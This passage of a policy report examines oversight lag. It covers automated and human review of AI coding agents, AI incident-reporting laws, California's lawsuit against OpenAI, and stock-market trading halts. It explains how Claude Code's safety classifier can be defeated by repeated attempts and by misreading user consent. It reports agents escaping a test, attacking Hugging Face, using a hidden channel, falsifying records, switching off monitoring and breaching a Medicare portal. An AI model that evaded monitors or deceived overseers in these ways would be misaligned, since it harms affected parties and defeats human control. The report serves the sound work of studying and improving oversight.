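| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Automated review overtook human review within months of the announcement. People commented on a smaller share of pull requests, but the total grew so much that the number with a written human comment still rose to roughly 1.7 times its earlier level, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The number without one roughly quadrupled. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment about doubled.

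The team seems to have reached a fixed capacity. If review had a threshold like the one in the invented example, careful work per reviewer should have fallen as the load grew, and by this measure it did not. The company let the excess bypass its reviewers instead of piling up. Even so, after allowing for size, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests by the same author in the same month.

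Less human review did not lead to a visible rise in faults. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature. He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code is becoming harder to maintain. A company also undoes a bad change only if someone notices the problem, which may happen less often when fewer people read the code.

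The figures may have stayed stable because the automated reviewers caught most of what people used to catch, or because much of the earlier human review made little difference to faults of this kind. The data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also come from one company that was unusually keen on AI and did not limit its developers' use of it, and there is no similar company without AI to compare it with.

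*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that human attention has also declined in open-source AI projects. It compares pull requests from early 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from late 2025 to mid-2026, in projects run by 224 organisations. In the later period, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detectable AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use, but this gap disappears if every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific contributors may account for it.

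The rate was far lower for 42 accounts that used automation to submit at least 300 pull requests in a quarter. It fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Among projects that were active throughout, it was about 40%, so part of the drop came from a change in which projects were in the data.

Reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell by more than half, even where there was no sign of AI use, which was a larger change than the one in how many pull requests got a review. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor's output of code almost tripled. Reviewers may therefore have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code, which would match the fixed capacity at He and colleagues' company. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since good code needs fewer of them.

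### Automated review with people at fewer points

One response is to have software review routine actions while people review only plans and irreversible steps, which again puts a fast review loop inside a slow one.

Claude Code's classifier is an example of fast, automated review. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent's justifications can't affect its decision. A quick filter flags suspicious actions, along with 8.5% of harmless ones. A slower check reconsiders only the flagged actions, which cuts the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raises the share of dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases, from 6.6% to 17%. When the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, it has to stop and ask a person.

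This largely removes the queue. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, agents would have to take 15,000 harmless actions an hour to produce 60 false alarms, the number of requests that overloaded the team in the first example. Most of those would never reach a person, because the agent would find another way to do the task. Fatigue also doesn't affect the classifier.

The classifier still makes more mistakes as the volume of work grows. If it blocks 89% of dangerous actions, about one gets through when agents attempt ten a month, and about 11 get through when they attempt 100. Like the lag of a linear follower, the number that get through rises in proportion to the driver, here the volume of work, and eventually exceeds any fixed margin unless the classifier improves or the agents attempt fewer dangerous actions.

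The classifier is also vulnerable to repeated attempts. Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, but an agent that kept trying dangerous routes would get three attempts before the classifier handed over to a person. If each had an independent 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 30%, though real attempts are unlikely to be independent.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Being asked to tidy up a pull request, for example, isn't permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Only the user knows exactly what they meant, so human approval can help here in a way that better detection of dangerous commands cannot.

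Outside testing can help developers find and fix such weaknesses faster. In a two-week project, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial examples and recommended changes. After Anthropic made improvements, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%, including on examples Anthropic had never seen. Automated monitoring may still get harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening.

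Reviewing plans makes better use of people's time, because one decision can cover hundreds of actions. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one company. Many put considerable effort into planning with the agent and splitting the work into small tasks, but they rarely watched it work. One said of the steps between plan and result, "I don't care what it does". Several judged the result largely by the plan, as if the agent must have followed it.

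That assumption is risky because agents can depart from their plans. Approving a plan therefore protects the user only if something checks the agent's actions against it. A classifier that compares commands with the user's instructions could do part of this, and people could review any departures. The developers in these interviews mostly gave their agents small tasks, so their habits may not work for an agent that runs overnight.

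People also need to understand the work well enough to judge a plan. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents erodes the skills that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when they have to step in. If so, a team's capacity to review could decline over months as its agents take on more work, more slowly than it would from fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, giving them practice without AI and adding deliberate pauses before important decisions. Their position paper relies mainly on research into other kinds of automation and doesn't measure how fast reviewers of coding agents lose their skills.

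Bodkin and colleagues propose to test for that loss directly through "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to hold back any release that depended on the work until they could. The number of audits needn't grow with the amount of code. If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 audits chosen at random have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, whether there are 100 projects or 10,000. If only 5% would fail, 90 audits are enough for the same chance. The audits are designed to reveal a general loss of understanding and would miss most individual mistakes. Nobody has yet tried them at a leading AI company.

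Anthropic's testers missed five out of six dangerous commands before they had time to tire, so showing people fewer prompts may not be enough for steps that nobody can undo. A company could test its own reviewers by occasionally planting a fake dangerous request, as the experiment did. It could also require them to do more than click. Claude Code's classifier, for example, is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending private code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to switch out of automatic mode or run the command personally.

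## AI laws and incident-reporting deadlines

A company may need only weeks to change how it reviews its AI agents' work. A government moves more slowly, and it may not know about a dangerous event inside a company until the company reports it. AI laws set reporting deadlines of hours or days to shorten that wait, but the laws can take years to write and put into effect.

### What starts the clock

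The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires companies to report serious incidents involving "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary EU code of practice, published in July 2025. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* cover "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

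| Rules | Deadline for a report | The clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other serious incidents | becomes aware of the incident |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | becomes aware that its model was involved |
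| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | discovers the incident or the imminent risk |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe so (for the 24 hours, discovers the risk) |

Each of these deadlines starts when the company learns of an incident, not when the incident occurs. The enacted text of SB 53 counts its 15 days from discovery of the incident, although a California State Assembly analysis describes them as running from the incident itself. New York's wording leaves less room for delay because a company that has the facts can't gain time by putting off a formal finding.

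SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The EU's duty to report incidents with high-risk systems took effect in August 2026. A few days earlier, however, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act, had postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty seems to cover almost nothing until December 2027. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code of practice specifies how many days that allows.

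### The days before discovery

Suppose agents escape from a test on day 0 and their developer notices on day 11, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in July 2026. If the developer then has 15 days to report the escape, the report can arrive as late as day 26.

| Deadline after discovery | Latest day for the report | Share of the wait that comes before discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | Day 26 | 42% |
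| 5 days | Day 16 | 69% |
| 72 hours | Day 14 | 79% |
| 24 hours | Day 12 | 92% |

Cutting the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours saves 12 days, slightly more than noticing the escape immediately would have saved. Shortening the deadline further would save little, because most of the remaining delay comes before anyone notices the escape.

None of these deadlines would have protected Hugging Face, because the attack was over before OpenAI's alert. OpenAI disclosed its role two days after the alert, so slow reporting was not the problem. Prompt reports are more useful for warning other possible victims and showing regulators what kinds of failure are happening.

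A deadline that starts at discovery also gives a company no reason to look harder for incidents. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify critical incidents and how they manage the risk that a model they use internally gets around their oversight. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, even if nothing has gone wrong. But the law doesn't limit how long detection may take.

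### Incidents that nobody has to report

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a "critical safety incident" in the same way, and most of the definition requires serious harm. It covers death or injury resulting from a loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring is the only case that doesn't require harm, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk.

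The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so whether SB 53 required a report would depend on the deception clause. The agents did use a hidden channel and falsify some records, but lawyers could dispute whether this deceived OpenAI and how much it increased catastrophic risk. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, describes a later case that may come closer to meeting the clause, in which OpenAI found that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

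A high reporting threshold prevents regulators from receiving more reports than they can handle, but it also keeps them from learning about near misses, which could reveal a failure before it kills anyone. In the oversight loop, the state therefore begins detection only after most of the margin is gone.

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

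At least two months passed between the breach and the news of it. If OpenAI had noticed the breach immediately, a 15-day deadline would have required a report by mid-July, and a 72-hour deadline by 3 July. If it had noticed only in September, neither deadline would have helped. The American laws probably would not have covered a breach with minor effects, and their ordinary reports go to a state agency, not to the government of the country where the harm occurs.

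### What happens after a report

An incident report helps only if someone acts on it. SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to review each report but sets no deadline. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is unclear what consequences the reports will have. The state's public records law does not apply to the reports, so the public will see only anonymised totals in a yearly summary that starts in January 2027. An incident that the office reviews just after one summary may not appear in public for a year.

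The EU AI Act gives the regulator seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures. If a national authority suspects a violation in a system that the EU's AI Office supervises, it can ask the office to step in, but the amendment gives the office up to four months to say whether it will.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under two existing laws that were not written for AI agents. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other is its law against public nuisances. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November, 118 days after OpenAI disclosed its role.

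The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own account of the signals it saw in May and June gives that claim some support, although an escape from a test is easier to foresee than an attack on a particular company.

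The complaint's most important allegation for reporting laws is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, about two thirds of the known incidents were missing from the public record. Some may have been trivial, and the total doesn't show how many met the legal definition of a critical incident. Still, the gap suggests that a regulator with the power to demand records can learn far more than one that waits for a company to publish them.

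OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to its detailed reports and stronger safeguards. A court has not yet ruled. Four months is quick for a government to investigate and sue, but the company's obligations won't change until there is a judgment or a settlement. The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, so their effect depends heavily on how a court counts violations.

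### The EU AI Act from proposal to application

The AI Act shows how a law can fall behind at several different stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2023 | Parliament and the member states reach a political agreement |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply |
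| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans apply |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to listed uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

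The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations, so that part of the proposal was out of date before the Act passed. Once the Act was in use, lawmakers amended its list of bans, explaining that they had to extend it because of the spread of systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse.

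Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties because neither the technical standards nor the national enforcement authorities were ready in time. They gave the listed uses another 16 months and regulated products another 12. The amendment took effect six days before the main deadline it postponed, so companies were unsure until almost the last week whether they had to meet it.

Many systems will not have to comply even when the new dates arrive. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. Such systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, more than nine years after the proposal, even if their design does not change.

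This is a long lag, but it does not look like tipping. The delay arose because institutions were slow to do their preparatory work, and lawmakers tightened other parts of the Act in the same amendment. An unofficial guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because the amendment also added bans and gave the AI Office new enforcement powers. Further postponements, each justified by the backlog from the last, would be stronger evidence that the correction was weakening as the lag grew.

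The amendment also shows that the EU can move faster when it has to. It entered into force 250 days after the European Commission proposed it in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). The AI Act itself took almost five times as long. But changing dates and adding to an existing law is easier than writing a new one, and the approaching deadline put pressure on everyone to agree.

### Updating rules without a new law

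In delegated rule-making, lawmakers give an agency the power to fill in or change parts of a law. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use this power to add uses to the high-risk list or to change the amount of computing power above which the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can't add bans this way, so the two new bans needed a new law.

Delegated rules are not always much faster than amendments. Once the Commission has adopted one, Parliament and the member states have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. The objection period alone is between a third and three quarters of the time the whole amendment took, and it starts only after the Commission has drafted the rule and consulted experts. The amendment also asks the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product-safety laws can replace some of the AI Act's duties. With the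 longest objection period, those rules might not take effect until February 2028, about 18 months after the amendment. These are upper limits, and Parliament and the member states can shorten the wait by saying early that they won't object.

New York delegated more broadly. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, six months after the legislature passed it, but objected that its duties lacked "adequate specificity". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the amended version, signed in March 2026, gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives the law's passage as June 2025 and its start date as January 2027, so the regulator can't show how quickly it will use its powers until about 18 months after the legislature's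 vote.

Some laws instead require officials to check regularly whether the rules are out of date. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update SB 53's definitions of frontier models and covered developers. This review does not have to include the definition of a critical safety incident, although the attack on Hugging Face suggests that this definition may need revision sooner. New York's annual report, starting in 2028, can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act.

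A yearly review keeps lawmakers from forgetting a rule, but it cannot keep the rule current with models that improve every month. After officials recommend an update, lawmakers still have to enact it, and SB 53 took almost nine months to go from proposal to enactment. A development that just missed one review would wait a year for the next, so an update that moved as quickly as SB 53 would arrive about 21 months after the development.

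Kolt and colleagues also point out that such mechanisms don't specify what evidence should trigger a change. For example, it is unclear what the EU would have to learn before it added a use to the high-risk list. They don't think this is necessarily a defect, because rules that try to anticipate every situation also have limits. But it leaves officials to argue about whether the evidence is strong enough before they can start on the response. For much the same reason, the researchers who studied the simulated fishery wanted managers to set in advance the level at which they would act.

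Making rules easy to change also makes them easy to abolish. For example, the October 2023 US executive order on AI set reporting requirements without waiting for Congress to pass a law, but the next president revoked it in January 2025.

A standing duty avoids much of this by describing a result instead of a technique. The EU's new bans apply to a general image generator if people can foreseeably use it to make the prohibited images and its provider has not taken "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent this. According to the amendment, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. The standard therefore rises as filters improve, without anyone amending the law. The drawback, as with other broad duties, is uncertainty about what counts as adequate.

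SB 53 has a similar effect by requiring developers to write their own safety frameworks, follow them and review them at least once a year. A developer can change its framework as quickly as its technology changes, but must publish any important change with a justification within 30 days. This is the fastest of these ways to update a rule, but it lets companies write the rules they must follow.

### Whether the law has to match the pace of AI

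How much the delay matters depends on what the law has to keep up with, and Bengio and colleagues focus on what AI can do. In February 2026, they reported that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. If task length kept tripling every year, it would grow more than fourfold during the 16 months by which the EU postponed its main high-risk duties. They also found that most efforts to manage AI's risks were still voluntary.

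Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who contributed to that report, argue for a different driver. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products, and both from diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change their habits, and slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Factories, for example, took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. The essay cites a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

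If diffusion is the driver, λ changes more slowly than headlines about new models suggest, and a law with a response time of several years may keep its lag within the margin. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour policies that make society more resilient over drastic measures against hypothetical future systems.

The evidence on AI adoption is mixed. At least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, and Bengio and colleagues found that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, probably fewer than one in ten people used it. Weekly use is also weak evidence that people have handed over important decisions. Adoption can be very fast where the work is already digital. The software company that He and colleagues followed doubled its pull requests per engineer in ten months.

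Some dangers don't depend on diffusion, which is a harder problem for the argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test, and one of the models behind the attack had no customers. Harm of this kind depends on how capable the newest models are and how many agents a few companies run.

The AI Act's high-risk duties cover hiring, credit and other uses that become dangerous as organisations adopt AI, so a 16-month delay is less serious where adoption is slow. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address dangers inside the leading developers, where Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about slow adoption applies least.

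### The case for slow deliberation

Legislatures are slow partly by design, because people accept a law they dislike more readily if they or their representatives had a chance to object before it passed. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that constitutions assume a slow, deliberative legislature, and that pressure for speed tends to shift power to the executive. Delegated rule-making is a mild version of that shift, and the three-month objection period helps keep it accountable.

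Consultation can also improve a rule. The AI Act originally required all companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff understood AI well enough. Businesses and others told the EU that one strict duty would not suit every kind of organisation, and the amendment now requires companies only to take measures to support their staff's understanding. Critics could call this a weaker rule, and companies have an interest in asking for one, but lawmakers still learned something from the Act's early use that they could not have known in 2021.

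Enforcement is slow for similar reasons. Before the AI Office can find that a company has broken the EU AI Act, it must send the company its preliminary findings, explain what it plans to do and respect the company's right to a defence. Removing these steps would save time but make mistakes more likely and harder to correct.

These are good reasons to take time deciding which conduct to ban or whom to punish, but much weaker reasons to take months to discover an incident or to leave a report unread. When a government learns about a breach in September instead of June, the delay doesn't give anyone a right to be heard. A legislature can also spend years debating a standing duty and still let an agency enforce it within days.

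### Regulators with AI agents

Agents could speed up parts of a regulator's work. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI systems may operate at too large a scale for people to check by hand, so automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. The EU's AI Office now has the legal power to order companies to give it access to the AI systems it supervises and to explain how they work, which would help.

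There is little evidence of how much time AI tools save regulators. In May 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration quoted one of its officials as saying that an AI tool had cut some scientific review tasks from three days to minutes. This is one official's account of selected tasks, published by an agency that was promoting the tool. Two months later, CNN reported that staff had found the agency's AI assistant citing nonexistent studies. Checking the citations would use up some of the time saved.

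In a closer comparison, Hugging Face used AI to help analyze the July 2026 attack in hours instead of days. A regulator with the same records could presumably work as fast, but it would first need to get them. In California, more than two months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the subpoena.

Faster analysis would shorten only one step of an enforcement case. Suppose a case takes 140 days, with 20 spent analysing records and the rest spent on notices, replies and decisions. If AI agents cut the analysis to one day, the case would still take 121 days. The saving would be larger in routine work that doesn't involve a formal accusation, such as reading every incident report on the day it arrives and comparing it with earlier ones. SB 53 sets no deadline for that work, and the state might notice a pattern across several companies before any one of them could.

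## Trading halts in stock markets

No regulator can analyse records and send notices fast enough to stop harm that spreads in minutes. Stock exchanges have this problem whenever trading programs malfunction or panic spreads, because the programs can send thousands of orders in a second. Exchanges therefore decide in advance when trading should stop.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within 36 minutes. The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes their findings at length.

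| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32:00 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:45:28 p.m. | With the E-Mini down 5.1%, an automatic rule pauses trading in it |
| 2:45:33 p.m. | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 3:08 p.m. | The E-Mini is almost back to its earlier price |

The program aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a rule meant to pace the selling allowed it to speed up. The program produced the largest net change in any trader's daily position that year, and few buyers were willing to hold what it sold. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, objects that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume, but much of that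 volume came from traders who bought and quickly sold again.

By 2:45:28, buy orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day, and the E-Mini had fallen to 1,056 points, according to CME Group. Buyers withdrew as the price fell, so the correction weakened as the gap grew, which is a necessary condition for rate-induced tipping. A single crash can't show whether there was a critical rate of selling. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that the fastest traders made the crash worse by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could, but did not cause it.

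Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but nobody had to, because the exchange had set the rule for the pause beforehand. The pause gave buyers a moment to return. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of such pauses. The timing suggests that this one helped, but it is impossible to test what would have happened without it.

The halt also covered only futures, and some individual shares kept falling after the E-Mini had begun to recover. CME Group partly blamed the New York Stock Exchange, which had slowed trading in some shares, so that orders moved to other exchanges with few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40, and some Accenture shares sold for one cent.

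Regulators added safeguards before they had fully explained the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their preliminary findings to 18 May and their final ones to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. In June, the SEC approved a five-minute trading halt for any covered share whose price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

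### Knight Capital

Price-based halts may not protect a firm from its own software. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how a botched update cost Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of American share trading, more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old program, out of use since 2003. The new type of order switched that program on by accident. The program could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more orders. Starting from 212 customer orders, it made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second.

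Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the system sending the orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion that it would have to buy back. If these positions grew at an even pace, they passed $2 million in about one second. At that pace, a stop set at 100 times the limit would have acted within a minute and a half, when Knight had 3% of its final position.

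Instead, Knight's staff looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This activated the old program on those servers too and made the problem worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

An SEC rule already required brokers to have automatic limits, and Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied. The year before, it had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, but it fixed only that fault. The exchanges' halts respond to prices, so they were no substitute for a limit on Knight's own orders. The SEC reports that Knight's trades contributed to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks, including moves of more than 10% in 37, but it lists no such moves for the other 79.

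### How today's halts work

American exchanges now use two kinds of halt. Price bands, officially called Limit Up–Limit Down (LULD), apply to individual shares, and market-wide halts stop trading in all of them. The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the bands. The market-wide rules appear in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges, their self-regulatory body and trading firms wrote at the SEC's request.

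| Halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | Orders stay at the band's edge for 15 seconds. The edge is 5% from the recent average price for the largest companies and 10% for most others | 5 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 1 | S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 2 | S&P 500 falls 13% before 3:25 p.m. | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide, level 3 | S&P 500 falls 20% at any time | Rest of the day |

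If a large company's shares have averaged $25 over the past five minutes, nobody can trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. This range is wider for shares that cost $3 or less, and for some others near the close of trading. The exchange that lists the shares declares any trading pause and, according to the LULD Plan, may extend it by five minutes.

Because the average moves with the price, the bands limit how fast the price can move. When a price falls steadily, its five-minute average lags by about two and a half minutes. The gap reaches 5% if the price falls by about 2% a minute, or somewhat less because the average updates in steps. A share that fell by 1% a minute could therefore lose 45% of its value in an hour without triggering a pause. The market-wide halts depend on the total fall since the previous day, so a slow decline can trigger them too.

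Neither the size nor the speed of the stock market's fall on 6 May 2010 triggered a market-wide halt. According to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers* (2020), the consensus was that a halt would have been better, and the thresholds were then tightened.

### Evidence for and against halts

The 15-second wait filters out many brief disturbances. In 2025, prices reached the edge of a band 97,195 times, but only 10,763 of these episodes, about one in nine, led to a pause. That is about 43 pauses per trading day. The LULD Operating Committee, which consists of the exchanges and their self-regulatory body, sees no need to change the bands. The counts alone don't distinguish pauses that prevented a bad trade from those that delayed a good one.

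Trading paused 1,278 times on 24 August 2015, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of those pauses, 1,058 affected just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that people can buy and sell like shares, an average of more than three pauses each. Many of the shares inside the funds had not yet started trading in New York, partly because of other safeguards, so traders struggled to value the funds. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) traces the price swings to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of buy and sell orders. A pause can't do much to bring orders back if traders still lack the information they need to place them.

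The same morning exposed a weakness in the market-wide halt. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces findings by the SEC, explains that the S&P 500 index used the previous Friday's prices for shares that had not opened on their main exchange. The index showed a fall of only 5.2%, while a large fund that tracks it fell by 7.8%. With current prices, the index would probably have fallen far enough to trigger the 7% halt. A halt might not have helped, though, because the fund hit its low by 9:35 and had risen above its opening price by 9:40, before a 15-minute halt could have ended.

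According to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*, there had been only one market-wide trading halt, in 1997, before the COVID-19 pandemic set off four in ten days.

| Date in March 2020 | Start of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

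On three of the four days, the market closed below the level that had triggered the halt. These further falls don't mean the halts failed, since a halt is meant to prevent panic and mistakes, and investors had good reason to think companies were worth less. The MWCB Working Group concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concludes that they were stabilising overall, though its evidence is more mixed. Just after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened, but people also bought more of the hardest-hit shares.

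Critics worry that halts cause the panic they are supposed to prevent. If traders expect a halt at 7%, they may rush to sell at 6% for fear of being locked in, and so trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. The World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group with an interest in defending halts, found the opposite in March 2020, when traders tended to hold back just before trading stopped. But three of the four halts that month came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left little time for a rush. Four halts in one crisis also cannot rule out a magnet effect in a slower decline.

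Exchanges have since proposed price bands for overnight trading before offering it, instead of waiting for a crash. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes their plan to start with fixed limits, typically 20% above or below the day's last prices, and refine them once they have data. The exchanges accept that these limits may sometimes block a justified price change.

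### Batch auctions

A halt interrupts fast trading only in an emergency, while batch auctions would reduce the reward for speed all the time. In ordinary trading, an exchange handles orders one by one as they arrive. If good news breaks about a company, the first trader to react can buy from someone who hasn't yet raised their price, so traders can profit from being even a thousandth of a second ahead.

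In a batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them all at a single price. Arriving first within the interval brings no advantage. A trader who is one millisecond faster than a rival gains only if the interval ends between their two orders. With a tenth-of-a-second interval, the chance of that is 1% for news that breaks at a random moment. Otherwise, both traders are in the same auction and have to compete on price.

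Exchanges already use auctions to open trading and to restart it after a halt. Kirilenko and colleagues favour short pauses that end in auctions. They prefer these to taxes or fees on fast trading, because they expect fast traders to pass those costs on to everyone else. But an auction can't create buyers, so if nearly everyone wants to sell, the price will be very low.

A similar approach could work where AI agents compete for a shared resource. A database could collect requests for a second and then serve each agent's first request before any agent's second, so an agent would gain nothing by flooding it. This would not help against agents that are not competing, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

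### Limits and halts for AI agents

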